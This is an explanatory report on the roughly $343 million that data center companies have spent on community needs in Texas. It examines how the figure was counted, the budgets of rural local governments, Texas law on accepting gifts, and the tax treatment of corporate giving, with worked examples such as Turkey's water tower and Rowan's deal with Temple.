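# Data center companies' $340 million in community spending in rural Texas

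## Data centers and local government in rural Texas

Data center companies have donated or invested more than $343 million in community needs across Texas, according to a count The Texas Tribune published on October 1, 2026. In *Data centers spend $340M to improve reputations in rural Texas*, Lozano Carver (2026) used news releases, meeting agendas and interviews to identify items ranging from a $3 million water tower in the town of Turkey to a $10,000 barbecue for first responders in Medina County. Lozano Carver describes the spending as an apparent effort to win over places that have fought the industry, while QTS (2026), the company replacing Turkey's tower, says growth requires this kind of responsible investment in local resources.

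### What developers are building, and where

A data center is a building or campus of computer servers with its own power supply and cooling. Older and smaller ones handle everyday internet traffic, such as email, streaming and bank transactions. The Texas Tribune attributes the current construction boom to AI, whose data centers need immense amounts of electricity around the clock and often a lot of water for cooling. But Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, told the Tribune that the vast majority of new data centers still serve cloud computing, meaning storage and software that customers reach over the internet. By May 2026, large projects had asked ERCOT, which runs the state's main electric grid, for an estimated 439 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. Data centers made up roughly 89 percent of those projects, and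 energy experts doubt that all of them will be built.

The company that builds a data center (the developer) is often not the company whose computers fill it (the tenant). At the campus outside Turkey, a third company owns the site. Lancium, an energy company, is the owner and supplies the electrical and civil works. QTS, part of the investment firm Blackstone's portfolio, will design, build and operate up to 11 buildings on about 465 acres, according to w.media's *QTS to build up to 11 data centers on Lancium's Texas campus*. QTS serves large technology companies, other businesses and government bodies. An executive of the developer Skybox Datacenters named the main tenants in Texas as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and Meta at a legislative hearing in April 2026, The Austin Chronicle reported. Residents may not learn the tenant's name until late in the process, possibly not before construction,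 and the company making promises at a county meeting may not be the one that occupies the buildings for the next few decades.

Developers come to Texas for cheap land, available power, fiber lines and a lack of local restrictions on business. The state also exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax. Rural counties have tracts of the size developers want, sometimes beside a major power line. Baxtel's *QTS*, an entry in an industry database, lists the Turkey campus as being on a 345-kilovolt line with a one-gigawatt grid connection. Rural counties also have willing sellers. Roland Ruiz, who manages the Edwards Aquifer Authority, a groundwater agency west and north of San Antonio, told the *Chronicle* that some families who had farmed for generations sold to data center companies as a way out of farming.

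In June 2026, Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford counted at least 248 planned projects in Texas, on top of 335 existing data centers (*A data center boom is coming to Texas. See where they're going*). Texas keeps no register, so the Tribune's reporters used two private databases, Cleanview and Data Center Map. North Texas would get 86 of the new projects, Central Texas 56 and West Texas 45. Close to half of the proposed sites are in unincorporated areas, outside any city's limits, compared with 12 percent of existing data centers.

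That shift leaves very small governments dealing with very large projects. Developers have proposed eight data centers on more than 7,600 acres in Hood County, which has 62,000 people, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *8 Data Centers Could Transform Small Texas County* (2026). Hall County, which includes Turkey, has 2,827 people and a median household income of $46,728, according to Census figures in City-Stats' *Hall County, TX*. Lancium and QTS expect their campus there to bring more than $10 billion in capital investment.

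### Local bodies and their powers

Local governments in Texas overlap, and each has its own budget. A city council oversees the streets and, in many small towns, the water system. The commissioners court, despite its name, is a county's elected governing body; it sets the county's budget and approves its contracts. School districts and hospital districts have their own boards and taxes. Outside the towns, water may come from a separate district or a nonprofit supplier. Volunteer fire departments generally collect no taxes and depend on contributions from cities and counties and on money their members raise.

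The Texas Comptroller, the state's tax and accounts office, lists ten bodies that levy property tax in Hall County: the county, four cities, three school districts, a hospital district and a groundwater district. A homeowner in the city of Turkey can owe tax to five of them. Companies can make gifts to any of these bodies, or to a fire department or museum, but the city and the county make most of the decisions that matter to a developer.

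Cities have much more power over data centers than counties do. A city controls land use within its limits through zoning, so a data center planned for a site that isn't zoned for it needs the council to change the zoning. San Marcos used its zoning power to ban data centers citywide. A city may also own something a developer wants. In College Station, the council unanimously rejected a land sale to an AI data center after hundreds of residents objected and a petition drew more than 5,000 signatures.

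Utilities give a city some further leverage, though less than residents tend to hope. Trey Wilson, a San Antonio lawyer with land-use experience, told The Texas Tribune that a city must offer service on reasonable terms, but can attach conditions for a heavy new user if it is already struggling to meet demand. Cities often require the developer to bring its own water supply. Wilson also said that neither a city nor a county can reject a project just because it is controversial. If one did, the developer could sue for deprivation of property rights.

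Counties have no zoning authority and typically run no utilities. Those that have tried to stop projects have mostly ended up in court or backed off. Hill County, south of Fort Worth, passed a one-year moratorium on new data centers and rescinded it after a developer filed a $100 million lawsuit. Two attempts at a moratorium failed in Hood County, where a state lawmaker warned commissioners that they were exceeding their authority. The commissioners then rejected one project's concept plan because it lacked critical information, such as where the water would come from, and tabled a vote on another. Developers sued the county twice.

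Developers can try to avoid city rules by building under county government instead. In April 2026 PowerHouse Data Centers dropped a rezoning request in Uhland, a small town southeast of Austin, hours before the council was to vote. The city told The Austin Chronicle that the company could still take its land out of the city's outer jurisdiction and build on the same site under Caldwell County, which has no zoning.

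A county can restrict the use of county roads, issue permits for septic systems, and decide whether to grant a tax abatement, an agreement not to collect part of a property tax for a set number of years. It controls little else. Jeff Snowden, a consultant who negotiates abatements, told the Tribune that any other safeguard a county wants, on noise, lighting or distance from houses, has to go into the abatement contract. He knew of no data center project that had gone through without an abatement. Snowden has a professional reason to think abatements important, but counties do have the legal power to refuse them even though they cannot refuse the data center itself, and most of their bargaining is over the abatement.

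On June 9, 2025, after hearing public comment, Hall County's commissioners unanimously approved a tax abatement for Lancium's campus, at a lower percentage than the company had asked for, the Caprock Courier (2025) reported. They met in a church fellowship hall in Memphis, the county seat, because the courthouse was under construction and they expected a crowd. Four days earlier, dozens of people had questioned Lancium's chief executive for three and a half hours at a town hall in Turkey, Texas.

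### Why local budgets are tight

Property tax is the main tax that funds local government in Texas. Local governments levied $89.4 billion in property tax in 2025, according to state figures compiled by the Texas Public Policy Foundation (2026), an advocacy group. School districts levied 46.6 percent of that total, counties 18.8 percent, cities 18.7 percent, and special districts, such as those for hospitals and water, the remaining 16 percent.

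The yearly levy is a simple product:

levy = taxable value ÷ 100 × tax rate per $100

Clay County, a rural county on the Oklahoma border, had $1,327,371,692 of taxable property in 2025 and a tax rate of $0.5773 per $100, according to its *2026 Tax Rate Calculation Worksheet* (2026). That comes to about $7.66 million for the year to run the courts, the jail, the sheriff's office and the roads. A county can collect more only if its property becomes more valuable, through rising prices or new construction, or if the commissioners raise the rate.

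Texas law limits how much a county or city can raise property taxes without an election. Each year, the county or city calculates a no-new-revenue rate, which Taylor County's *Notice About 2025 Tax Rates* (2025) defines as the rate that would bring in the same amount as last year from properties taxed in both years. Ligon reports in *Kerrville city leaders promise transparency during tax rate process after deadly flooding* that it may go up to 3.5 percent above that rate without an election, or 8 percent after a declared disaster. The resulting ceiling is called the voter-approval rate. The 3.5 percent applies to the part of the tax that funds daily operations, and debt payments are added on top. School districts follow separate rules.

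Some counties set their tax rates very close to the ceiling. The Lakelander (2025) reported that Hill County's 2025 rate was $0.452647 per $100, against a ceiling of $0.452649.

The limit does not apply to new construction in its first year, because the calculation compares only properties that were on the tax rolls in both years. This exception matters to a county considering a data center. Hill County expected over $2.5 million more in property tax than the year before, and over $1.7 million of that came from property new to the rolls. Jack County, northwest of Fort Worth, had a budget that raised $242,170.72 more than the previous year's, an increase of 3.49 percent. New property supplied only $24,127 of revenue, according to Jacksboro Newspapers' *County adopts budget, tax rate increase*. If wages and the prices of fuel and pipe rise 5 percent in a year, a county in that position can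 buy less even though it collects more.

Texas law lets small cities and counties exceed the 3.5 percent limit by using a de minimis rate, which allows them to raise up to $500,000 more for operations than the year before without triggering an automatic election. *Proposed Mineral Wells Tax Rate Would Add About $196* (Norman, 2026) reports that Mineral Wells, west of Fort Worth, proposed using this rate in August 2026, at a cost to the average homeowner of about $196 a year. In a town whose whole levy is well under $500,000, the small amount of taxable property and what its owners can afford constrain the budget far more than the state limit does.

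Lozano Carver describes rural Texas as facing a "fiscal cliff" from property tax cuts, inflation and economic uncertainty. Individual county budgets are tight, though they don't always show a cliff. Fannin County drew $2,382,136 from its reserves to balance its 2025–26 budget, North Texas e-News reported. Stephens County finished its own with about $30,000 to spare, according to Breckenridge American's *County commissioners adopt proposed FY26 tax rate*. A budget like that can cover salaries and road repairs, but not the large expenses that come due once in fifty years, which are common in water systems. Suzanne Bellsnyder, who publishes two newspapers in the Panhandle, told Lozano Carver that taxes pay for most infrastructure and "there's not a ton there."

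### One water tower against a year's taxes

Turkey's tower shows the scale. QTS describes the existing one as aging, and the Tribune puts the price of a replacement at $3 million.

Take the county first. Its property had an appraised value of $288,098,160 in 2025, according to the Texas Comptroller's *2025 Appraisal District Ratio Study* (2026). Utility property made up $119.6 million of that, more than all the single-family houses together. The figure is not quite taxable value, since it leaves out farmland that the state values as open space and does not subtract exemptions, but those two corrections pull in opposite directions. At Clay County's rate, property worth that much would yield:

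$288,098,160 ÷ 100 × $0.5773 ≈ $1.66 million a year

Floyd CAD's *CAD Annual Report 2023* (2023) lists a higher 2023 rate, $0.685, for Floyd County, a closer neighbor. That rate would bring in about $1.97 million, so the tower would cost a county of this size between 18 and 22 months of its entire property tax revenue. A 3.5 percent increase in that revenue would add between $58,000 and $69,000 a year. Even if the county set aside the whole increase, it would take more than forty years to pay for the tower.

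Towns rather than counties normally buy town water towers, and their tax bases are far smaller. In Motley County, just south of Turkey, the town of Matador had $20.9 million of taxable property in 2024 and Roaring Springs had $7.1 million, according to Motley CAD's *Annual Report 2024* (2024). Memphis proposed a city tax rate of $0.417753 per $100 for 2026 in the City of Memphis' *Small Taxing Unit Notice* (2026). The table applies that rate to Matador and Roaring Springs, and the two county rates to Hall County's appraised property.

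| Tax base | Value of property | Rate per $100 | Yearly levy | Years of levy to equal $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall County, at Floyd County's rate | $288.1 million | $0.685 | $1.97 million | 1.5 |
| Hall County, at Clay County's rate | $288.1 million | $0.5773 | $1.66 million | 1.8 |
| A town like Matador | $20.9 million | $0.417753 | $87,000 | 34 |
| A town like Roaring Springs | $7.1 million | $0.417753 | $30,000 | 101 |

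Towns usually fund water works by charging for water, borrowing, and applying for state and federal money, rather than out of a single year's property tax. But repaying even an interest-free loan of $3 million over thirty years would take $100,000 a year, more than a town like Matador collects in property tax annually.

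## How the $343 million was counted

Turkey's $3 million tower is less than 1 percent of the community spending that Lozano Carver counted across Texas. The Texas Tribune describes the total as the first of its kind for the state, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with to see whether companies give more now than they did a few years ago.

### Where the figures came from

Lozano Carver's count covers about a year of spending. It draws on news releases, public meeting agendas and interviews with local officials, which tend to reveal different kinds of payment. Companies issue news releases about spending they want to publicize, often when they promise the money rather than when they pay it. Agendas list what a city council, commissioners court or school board has to vote on, such as accepting a donation or signing a contract. A check to a private charity needs no public vote, so it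 may never appear on an agenda. Local officials can say whether money arrived, but mostly for their own town.

The Tribune calls its total a likely undercount because companies don't make every donation public. Developers can also use nondisclosure agreements and shell companies to keep the details of their deals from the public, and even state officials say they need more transparency from the industry, according to *Why it's so hard to find information about Texas data centers* (Goldenstein and Foxhall, 2026). A shell company is a legal entity with little or no business of its own. If one bought a town a fire truck, a reporter who saw its name on the agenda might not know that a data center developer was paying.

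A count in dollars also leaves out volunteers' hours unless someone assigns them a dollar value. Google, for example, describes its support for Haskell County, where it is building, as donations, grants and volunteer efforts.

Google has also been a financial supporter of The Texas Tribune, a nonprofit partly funded by corporate sponsors. The Tribune disclosed this beneath an article on Google's plans for Texas. The support doesn't seem to have softened Lozano Carver's article, which refers to the companies' "bottomless bank accounts", but it is relevant when the Tribune reports on Google's gifts.

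### What the total mixes together

Donations missing from the count would make the real figure higher than $343 million. Other features of the count could make it lower, depending on what the reader wants to measure.

The article says companies "donated or invested" the money, so the figure covers more than gifts. That phrase doesn't show how much was donated and how much was invested, and "invested" can mean anything from a voluntary contribution to a payment that a contract requires.

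Money paid is harder to distinguish from money promised. Lozano Carver writes that companies "have paid for" Turkey's tower, upgrades to a museum in Stamford and the barbecue in Medina County. The largest example is the $38 million that Rowan Digital Infrastructure, a developer planning a campus in Temple, announced for the city in September 2026, but part of that is still a promise.

Lozano Carver's opening summary describes the $38 million as money for Temple's water infrastructure. The article's fuller breakdown, republished in The Gilmer Mirror as *Data centers pump $340M into rural Texas projects* (2026), lists $25 million for a water infrastructure program in South Temple and $10 million for storing water in an aquifer and recovering it later, a total of $35 million. The missing $3 million matches what Rowan has promised, if voters approve a bond, toward rebuilding the Sammons Community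 Center, which a tornado destroyed. Williams (2026), in *Temple voters to decide on a $15 million bond*, reported that the council had put the bond on the November 3 ballot. About 8 percent of the Temple money was therefore apparently not for water and depended on an election a month after the Tribune published its total.

The rest is better supported. *Temple council approves Rowan data center tax break, $38M investment deal* (Williams, 2026) reports that the council approved a $38.5 million infrastructure deal along with a tax break for Rowan's last data center project in Temple. Most of the money is therefore a contract commitment, which is stronger than a pledge in a news release, but the city does not have the cash yet. The approved figure is $500,000 more than the sum of the listed parts.

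A resident who spoke at the council's September 17 meeting disputed that the money was a donation. According to the automatic captions for Red Tape Recordings' *City of Temple* (2026), the resident gave the same breakdown of $25 million, $10 million and $3 million, but said that Rowan already owed the city the $25 million under contract. If that is right, only $10 million of the announced money was both new and certain. The claim comes from an opponent and is unconfirmed, but it could be checked against the contracts. Money that Rowan already owed would still pay for pipes, so it would count as company spending on public needs but not as a donation.

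Some of the money may also pay for things that the data centers need. Another speaker at the same meeting described a contract under which the city would supply Rowan with extra cooling water if the company built a city well. This claim is also unconfirmed, but when any city requires a developer to bring its own water supply, that spending is closer to a construction cost than to a gift, even if residents end up using the same pipes. Separating the two would require knowing what each city would have built without the data center, which can't be determined from the phrase "community needs" that the Tribune uses for the whole $343 million.

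The total depends partly on when recurring grants and funds are counted. The Tribune mentions community action grants, which companies use for repeated payments in the places where they build. A count could include one year's payment or the whole commitment. For a fund, it could include the amount the company announces or the amounts it later hands out. Community Impact (2025) reported that Google's $30 million Energy Impact Fund would support local organizations from 2026 on work such as weatherizing homes and public schools. If a school district received $100,000 from the fund, the $30 million would appear in Google's news release and the $100,000 on the school board's agenda, and a count that used both would include the same $100,000 twice. There is no sign that the Tribune made this mistake.

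### The items one can trace

The table first lists the payments the Tribune gives as examples, which are assumed to be part of the $343 million. It then lists other payments that data center companies have announced in Texas, which may or may not be part of that total. "Paid" means the Tribune or another outlet reports that the money was given, not that a bank record or a city's accounts confirm it.

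| Giver | Recipient or purpose | Amount | Form | Status | In the $343 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan | Temple, water infrastructure program | $25 million | Infrastructure | Contracted | Yes |
| Rowan | Temple, aquifer storage and recovery | $10 million | Infrastructure | Contracted | Yes |
| Rowan | Temple, Sammons Community Center | $3 million | Contribution to a building | Pledged, if the bond passes | Yes |
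| QTS | Turkey, water tower | $3 million | Infrastructure | Paid | Yes |
| A data center company | Stamford, museum upgrades | $400,000 | Gift | Paid | Yes |
| A data center company | Medina County, barbecue for first responders | $10,000 | Gift | Paid | Yes |
| Google | Haskell area, hospital, pregnancy center and other causes | "Millions" (not in the sum) | Gifts | Paid | Yes |
| Rowan | STEM centers at schools near Temple | Not in the sum | Gift | Pledged | Yes |
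| Google | Texas Water Impact Fund | Not in the sum | Fund | Announced | Unknown |
| Google | Energy Impact Fund, statewide | $30 million | Fund | Announced | Unknown |
| Compass Datacenters | Ellis County, animal shelter | $15 million | Gift | Paid | Unknown |
| Google | Texas Water Trade, coastal wetlands | $2.6 million | Conservation payment | Pledged | Unknown |
| Google | Farming and irrigation projects | Over $2 million | Conservation payment | Pledged | Unknown |

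The items marked "yes" that have an exact amount add up as follows:

$38,000,000 + $3,000,000 + $400,000 + $10,000 = $41,410,000

The traceable part of the $343 million comes to $41.4 million, or about 12 percent. Temple accounts for 92 percent of the traceable part, so most of it is one company's deal with one city. Without the $3 million that depends on the bond and the $25 million that the resident says Rowan already owed, the traceable part falls to $13.4 million, or about 4 percent of the $343 million. Including Google's gifts around Haskell would raise both sums somewhat.

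Adding the items that may or may not have been counted brings the sum to about $91 million, or 27 percent. Of these, the animal shelter looks most like the gifts the Tribune describes. Escamilla-Wendell (2026) reported in *Data center developer donates millions for Ellis County animal shelter, college* that Compass gave the money while it was seeking to build a new project in Red Oak and as opposition grew.

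Google's conservation money is harder to classify. Google says the $2.6 million will help the group Texas Water Trade create and improve up to 1,000 acres of wetlands along an estuary in southeastern Texas, far from its new campuses in Haskell and Armstrong counties. The farming money includes a program with the company Indigo Ag in the Dallas-Fort Worth area and an irrigation project with another company, N-Drip. One could reasonably count these projects as community needs or leave them out. Google's entries may also overlap, if it pays for some projects out of a fund that the table lists separately.

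The first sum leaves out roughly $302 million of the Tribune's total. Filling that gap would take about eight more deals the size of Temple's, a hundred water towers, or some 750 gifts like the one to Stamford's museum. Large commitments therefore probably make up most of the whole total as well, and they are the most likely to involve contracts, conditions and payments over several years. Checking this would require a list of every item with its date and status.

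### How much of it is rural

According to the Tribune's headline, companies put $340 million into "rural Texas projects", but the article gives the total as $343 million spent across the state. Other outlets can republish the Tribune's work for free. KRGV, a television station, ran the article as *Data centers pump $340M into rural Texas projects* (2026), with a summary that places the whole $343 million in rural Texas.

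Temple has just over 96,000 people, according to The Gilmer Mirror, about 34 times as many as all of Hall County. Its $38 million is 11 percent of the $343 million total, so if Temple doesn't count as rural, at most about $305 million went to rural places. Any statewide funds in the total would lower that limit further, because they aren't tied to a particular place until someone spends them.

Ranking by total dollars, however, understates what a payment can mean to a small place, because rural payments can be larger per person. Temple's deal comes to about $396 per resident. Turkey's tower comes to about $1,060 for each of Hall County's 2,827 people, and much more for each person in Turkey itself.

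Lozano Carver also writes that much of the money went to communities that have fought data centers. In Temple, for example, residents had opposed Rowan's projects for months before the council's vote. But companies mostly give where they plan to build, which is also where people organize against them. Gifts and opposition would overlap even if no company gave money to quiet its critics, so the overlap is weak evidence about motive.

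### The total beside the cost of building

In November 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would invest $40 billion in Texas through 2027, including in the new campuses in Armstrong and Haskell counties. The Tribune's total for all companies is 0.86 percent of that amount.

The Tribune counted about one year of community spending, while Google's plan runs for a little over two, which makes the share look smaller than it should. If Google spent evenly from the announcement to the end of 2027, it would spend about $19 billion a year, and $343 million would be 1.8 percent of that. But the $343 million comes from many companies, and adding the others' construction budgets would lower the percentage.

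Comparing a single company's payment with its own project avoids some of this difficulty.

| Community spending | Planned investment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rowan in Temple, $38 million | Temple campus, $4.2 billion | 0.9 percent |
| Google's Energy Impact Fund, $30 million | Google in Texas through 2027, $40 billion | 0.08 percent |
| QTS's tower in Turkey, $3 million | Lancium and QTS campus, more than $10 billion | Under 0.03 percent |

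The last two rows each count one payment, and Google and QTS may give more over the life of their projects. The planned investments are also uncertain, since companies can scale them back or cancel them. Even so, Rowan's share is about thirty times that of QTS's tower, which suggests that the size of a campus is a poor guide to how much the town beside it will receive.

These percentages measure how much the payments add to a developer's costs, and they show that a developer can replace a town's water tower without much effect on its own budget. They are less useful for judging whether a town got a good deal, because the town could not otherwise have had the company's construction budget. Most of that budget goes on buildings and equipment from which the company expects to earn a return.

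## Gifts and grants to local institutions

Most of the traceable money in the Tribune's count comes from one contract in Temple. Residents are more likely to see the far smaller payments to fire departments, schools, museums and charities.

### How a company finds a recipient

Rowan is building a campus called Project Cinco on about 400 acres south of Lytle, a small town southwest of San Antonio. Holder reports in *Rowan makes single largest donation in company history to Lytle VFD* that the company gave the town's volunteer fire department $300,000. Tim Alborg, who directs Rowan's government and community affairs, said at the presentation that the company had approached the fire chief, Roger Garcia, "before shovels hit dirt" to learn how the department worked. Rowan did not yet know at the time whether it would build in Medina County. A developer has reason to approach the fire chief early,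 both because local firefighters would answer an alarm at its campus and because it would want the chief's goodwill.

Alborg called the gift the largest community donation Rowan had made. Rowan included the department in a list of grants it published in April 2026, so the gift probably came before the company announced $38 million for Temple, which is about 127 times as large.

Companies also respond to needs that are already public. The SPCA, an animal welfare charity, ended its contract in Ellis County in 2025, and Compass then gave the county $15 million for a shelter. Chris Crosby, the company's founder, told Escamilla-Wendell that Compass asks about infrastructure needs wherever it builds, "as a long-term neighbor". In Freestone County, in East Texas, the data center operator CyrusOne gave $1.2 million for public safety. Officials had already estimated that compatible radios for the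 sheriff's office and first responders would cost about $900,000, according to Citizen Portal's *CyrusOne pledges $1.2 million to Freestone County for public safety*, a machine-written summary of the commissioners' meeting. The other $300,000 was for a fire department.

In each case the company talked to a few officials about a need whose cost they could estimate. This is quick, and the officials usually know what is broken. But a need that no official mentions, such as a private well running dry, is unlikely to get money.

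On January 13, 2026, Lytle's elementary school opened a STEM center, a classroom equipped for science, technology, engineering and math. Rowan provided it jointly with the Cal Ripken, Sr. Foundation, a charity that has set up more than 800 such centers nationwide, according to My Neighborhood News' *Lytle ISD Opens Innovative STEM Center With Support From Rowan* (2026). Fifth graders showed their work in coding, robotics and 3D printing to guests including the mayor and a Medina County commissioner, Larry Sittre. The superintendent, Dustin Breithaupt, said the center "will inspire curiosity and creativity in our students".

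### Haskell, Stamford and the barbecue

Google is building two data centers in Haskell County, north of Abilene. Lozano Carver says the company has given a total of "millions of dollars" in the area to the hospital, a pregnancy center and other causes. Rural hospitals in Texas often belong to a hospital district, whose accounts would show a large donation. A pregnancy center is usually a private charity that offers counseling and baby supplies and opposes abortion. A gift to one would be contentious in many of the cities where Google has offices, which suggests that local preferences guide at least some of the company's giving.

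The $400,000 for a museum in Stamford probably also came from Google, though the only evidence is the town's location. Stamford lies on the border of Jones and Haskell counties, beside Google's construction sites (Dennehy, 2026, *'You'd have to be nervous'*). The museum is probably the Museum of the West Texas Frontier, which is also the town's official visitor center (City of Stamford, *Visit Stamford & Local Attractions*). Dennehy reports that the town was considering how Google's growth would affect its water and infrastructure over the long term, and a museum gift addresses neither concern.

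It is less clear who paid for the $10,000 barbecue for Medina County's first responders. Rowan is the obvious candidate, because it has a campus under way in the county and had already given to firefighters there. But the barbecue is not among the five Medina County grants that Rowan announced for early 2026, and Microsoft has also been building data centers in the county, near Castroville.

### The vote to accept

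A private charity's directors can simply accept a gift, as can a volunteer fire department if, like most, it is a nonprofit corporation, but a county has to follow a statute. *Tex. Local Gov't Code Section 81.032* allows the commissioners court to accept money, property or labor on the county's behalf to carry out a function that the law gives the county or one of its officers, such as maintaining roads, running jails or equipping the sheriff with radios.

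The decision belongs to the whole commissioners court. In 2013 the Texas attorney general concluded that a county commissioner acting alone may not agree to let a private company pay for county road repairs (Opinion *GA-1010*). Attorney general opinions guide officials but do not bind courts of law.

The vote is often brief. Usually, an agenda item names the donor and the purpose, and a commissioner moves to accept the donation. Minutes from Uvalde County (2025) record such a motion for $10,000 from one man for a community center. Riecher's *County commissioners accept tractor donated for flood emergency* reports that Medina County's commissioners accepted a $40,139 tractor by a motion and a unanimous vote. At the same meeting, they spent nearly an hour in closed session on economic development negotiations and took no action afterward.

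The Texas Open Meetings Act also lets a public body discuss a contract for a prospective gift in private if an open discussion would weaken its position in negotiations with the donor. The body must still vote in public. Residents may therefore first hear of a gift after its terms are settled, and have only a few minutes to comment.

Cities and school districts have their own authority to accept gifts. A larger city with its own charter can generally do anything state law does not forbid, while a small general-law city has only the powers the state grants it, which include holding property. The Texas Education Code lets school trustees accept donations.

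A donor may attach conditions to a gift. The Texas Attorney General's *Opinion No. GA-1014* (2013) gives the fullest account of what is allowed. It concerns a proposal by several companies to give Waller County money for materials to repair a road of their choosing, if the county supplied the workers and machines and finished by a set date. The county's lawyer asked whether money offered on those terms was a gift.

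The opinion leaves that judgment to the commissioners, who may accept conditions that are reasonable and consistent with other law. But they cannot promise in advance how they will use their discretion. The opinion cites a 1918 Texas appeals court decision in concluding that a written agreement obliging the county to repair particular roads on a schedule would be unenforceable. A company can therefore give money for a road and have no way to make the county repair it.

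The 1918 case and the opinion both concern roads. The same reasoning seems to apply to a promise to approve a tax abatement in exchange for a fire truck, since that would also commit the commissioners' votes before they had heard the matter. If so, a company that gives money and is then refused an abatement could not sue to enforce the promise.

Since 2013, *Tex. Transp. Code Section 251.019* has required a county that accepts donated labor, money or materials for a road, culvert or bridge to sign a release of liability in the donor's favor. A developer whose trucks are wearing out a county road might prefer to donate the repair for that reason, although how much the release covers would depend on its wording.

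Ellis County's shelter shows how unclear a gift's terms can be to the public. Susie Hall, a resident of Waxahachie, the county seat, told the commissioners that "there will be something they're going to want in return". County Judge John Wray, who presides over the commissioners court, said the gift came with no conditions. He called it the county's first community benefits agreement with a gift of this kind, though that term normally means a contract in which a developer makes promises to win support for a project. Meanwhile, the county had offered Compass a tax abatement on an 890-acre site. The abatement came off the agenda before the commissioners met on June 23, 2026, and Crosby attributed its removal to the "noise" around it.

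### Gifts to the officials themselves

Texas law is much stricter when the money goes to the official who votes. Under chapter 36 of the Texas *Penal Code*, bribery means offering or taking a benefit in return for an official's decision, vote or other use of discretion. It is a second-degree felony, even if the payment comes after the vote. A "benefit" is a financial gain for the official or for someone in whose welfare the official has a direct and substantial interest. A contract for a commissioner's spouse could meet that definition, but new radios for the county normally would not, because they don't make any commissioner richer.

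A separate offense does not require a bargain. Officials with discretion over government contracts or payments may not accept any benefit from anyone they know has, or is likely to have, an interest in those contracts or payments. A similar rule covers officials who regulate or inspect the giver. Violating either rule is a misdemeanor, and so is offering the benefit if the giver knows the official may not accept it.

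This second offense has exceptions. Officials may accept a non-cash item worth less than $50, and they may accept food or entertainment as a guest if they report it where the law requires. A plate of brisket at a barbecue for first responders is well within those limits. The exceptions do not apply to bribery, however, so even a $15 plate would be illegal if an official accepted it in exchange for a vote.

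An official who receives a forbidden gift without asking for it may pass it on to a government body or a charity. The attorney general applied much the same logic in 2007 to a district attorney who wanted private donations to supplement the staff's pay. A direct gift to the employees would probably be illegal, but the commissioners court could accept the money and then pay them, according to a summary in Ezel's *Can a Texas district attorney accept private donations to pay office staff?*

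These laws bar a company from paying a commissioner but do little to restrict gifts to the commissioner's county, even if a gift arrives a month before an abatement vote and the commissioner can mention it at the next election.

### What a gift costs the company after tax

Federal tax law treats a gift less generously than a business expense, and the difference grew in 2026. Under section 170 of the Internal Revenue Code, a corporation can deduct gifts to charities, and to cities, counties or school districts if the gift serves a public purpose. For tax years beginning after December 31, 2025, it can deduct only the part of its yearly contributions between 1 percent and 10 percent of its taxable income. Congress added the 1 percent floor to the existing 10 percent ceiling in its 2025 tax law. Ordinary business expenses, which fall under section 162, have neither limit.

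Suppose a corporation has $100 million of taxable income and gives away $2 million in a year. The first $1 million falls below the floor, so only the other $1 million is deductible. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate:

saving as a gift = ($2,000,000 − $1,000,000) × 21% = $210,000

saving as a business expense = $2,000,000 × 21% = $420,000

A company with $10 billion of taxable income can deduct only the part of its charitable giving that exceeds $100 million a year. If its only gift that year were $300,000 for a fire department, the gift would not reduce its taxes. The same payment would save it $63,000 in tax if it were deducted as a business expense.

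A company can't avoid the floor by relabeling a gift as a business expense. Treasury regulations let a company deduct a payment to a charity as a business expense if the payment relates directly to its business and it reasonably expects a financial return in proportion to the amount. One of Compass's other gifts might qualify. In the summer of 2026, the company gave Texas State Technical College a $12.6 million building for a program that trains data center technicians, whom Compass and its competitors need to hire.

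A company can also lose a charitable deduction if it expects something in return for its gift. In *Ottawa Silica Co. v. United States* (1983), a mining company donated land for a high school, knowing that the school would bring roads to the rest of its property. A federal appeals court denied the deduction because the company expected a substantial benefit. A developer that gives land or money expecting a zoning change would face the same objection.

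Goodwill or easier permitting is a better explanation for this kind of giving than the tax deduction, because since 2026 a small gift by a large corporation has often brought no tax saving. Corporate tax returns are confidential, however, so the public can't see how a company treated a particular gift. Many developers are also partnerships, which pass deductions through to owners who may face different limits.

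### Grants that come round again

Companies that plan to run a data center for decades usually set up a grant program. Google's is called the Data Center Community Impact Program. Google has data centers in Midlothian, in Ellis County, and is building more in Red Oak, in the same county. The Ellis County Press reported that one round of grants there gave more than $125,000 to seven groups, or about $18,000 each on average. A ministry planned to buy tablets for fifth graders, a senior center with 300 members wanted new furniture, and a retreat would support veterans and first responders with post-traumatic stress. Cassie Street of REACH Council, which teaches families about drug misuse, said Google's support was "vital to expanding our mission".

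Meta gives money to local institutions through its Data Center Community Action Grants. The Temple Chamber of Commerce's *2026 Temple Data Center Community Action Grants Recipients* (2026) lists eight recipients in Bell County, five of which are schools, school district departments or other places of learning. Meta chooses the recipients, who must use the money to apply technology for the community's benefit or to teach science, technology, engineering, arts and math. The chamber's list doesn't include amounts, but a separate $25,000 gift from Meta to the Bell County Museum for science education, reported in My Kiss 103.1's *Meta Is The Source Of New Bell County Museum Funding*, suggests the scale.

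Rowan (2026) announced its Community Catalyst Program on April 2, 2026, and plans to name recipients every quarter. The first round went to eight organizations around Temple, five in Medina County and nine in Frederick County, Maryland. Rowan says it chose the recipients based on conversations with local leaders, nonprofits and neighbors, and it describes no application process.

| Program | Place | Recipients in one round | Amount |
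|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Community Impact | Ellis County | 7 | More than $125,000 |
| Meta, Community Action Grants | Bell County | 8 | Not listed |
| Rowan, Community Catalyst | Temple area | 8 | Not listed |
| Rowan, Community Catalyst | Medina County | 5 | Not listed |

Most of Rowan's Texas grants went to causes that hardly anyone would oppose, such as Meals on Wheels, a community garden, and housing for families who have lost their homes. A few went to organizations with a say in local development, including the Temple Chamber of Commerce, which also publicizes Meta's grants, and Go Medina, an economic development foundation. Go Medina had invited Rowan to present Project Cinco at its January 27 meeting, according to Perkins's *Go Medina crowd hears data center presentation*. A group that promotes business would probably have welcomed the project anyway, so the grant is poor evidence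 that Rowan bought its support. Still, residents who hear such a group praise the campus would want to know about the grant.

A small town can also come to depend on very few donors. New Life Community Development Center in Temple received grants from both Meta and Rowan in 2026.

These programs account for little of the $343 million the Tribune counted in Texas in roughly a year. Meta says it has donated over $75 million so far in all the American communities where it has data centers, which equals about 22 percent of that total. Google's round of giving in Ellis County equaled less than 0.04 percent.

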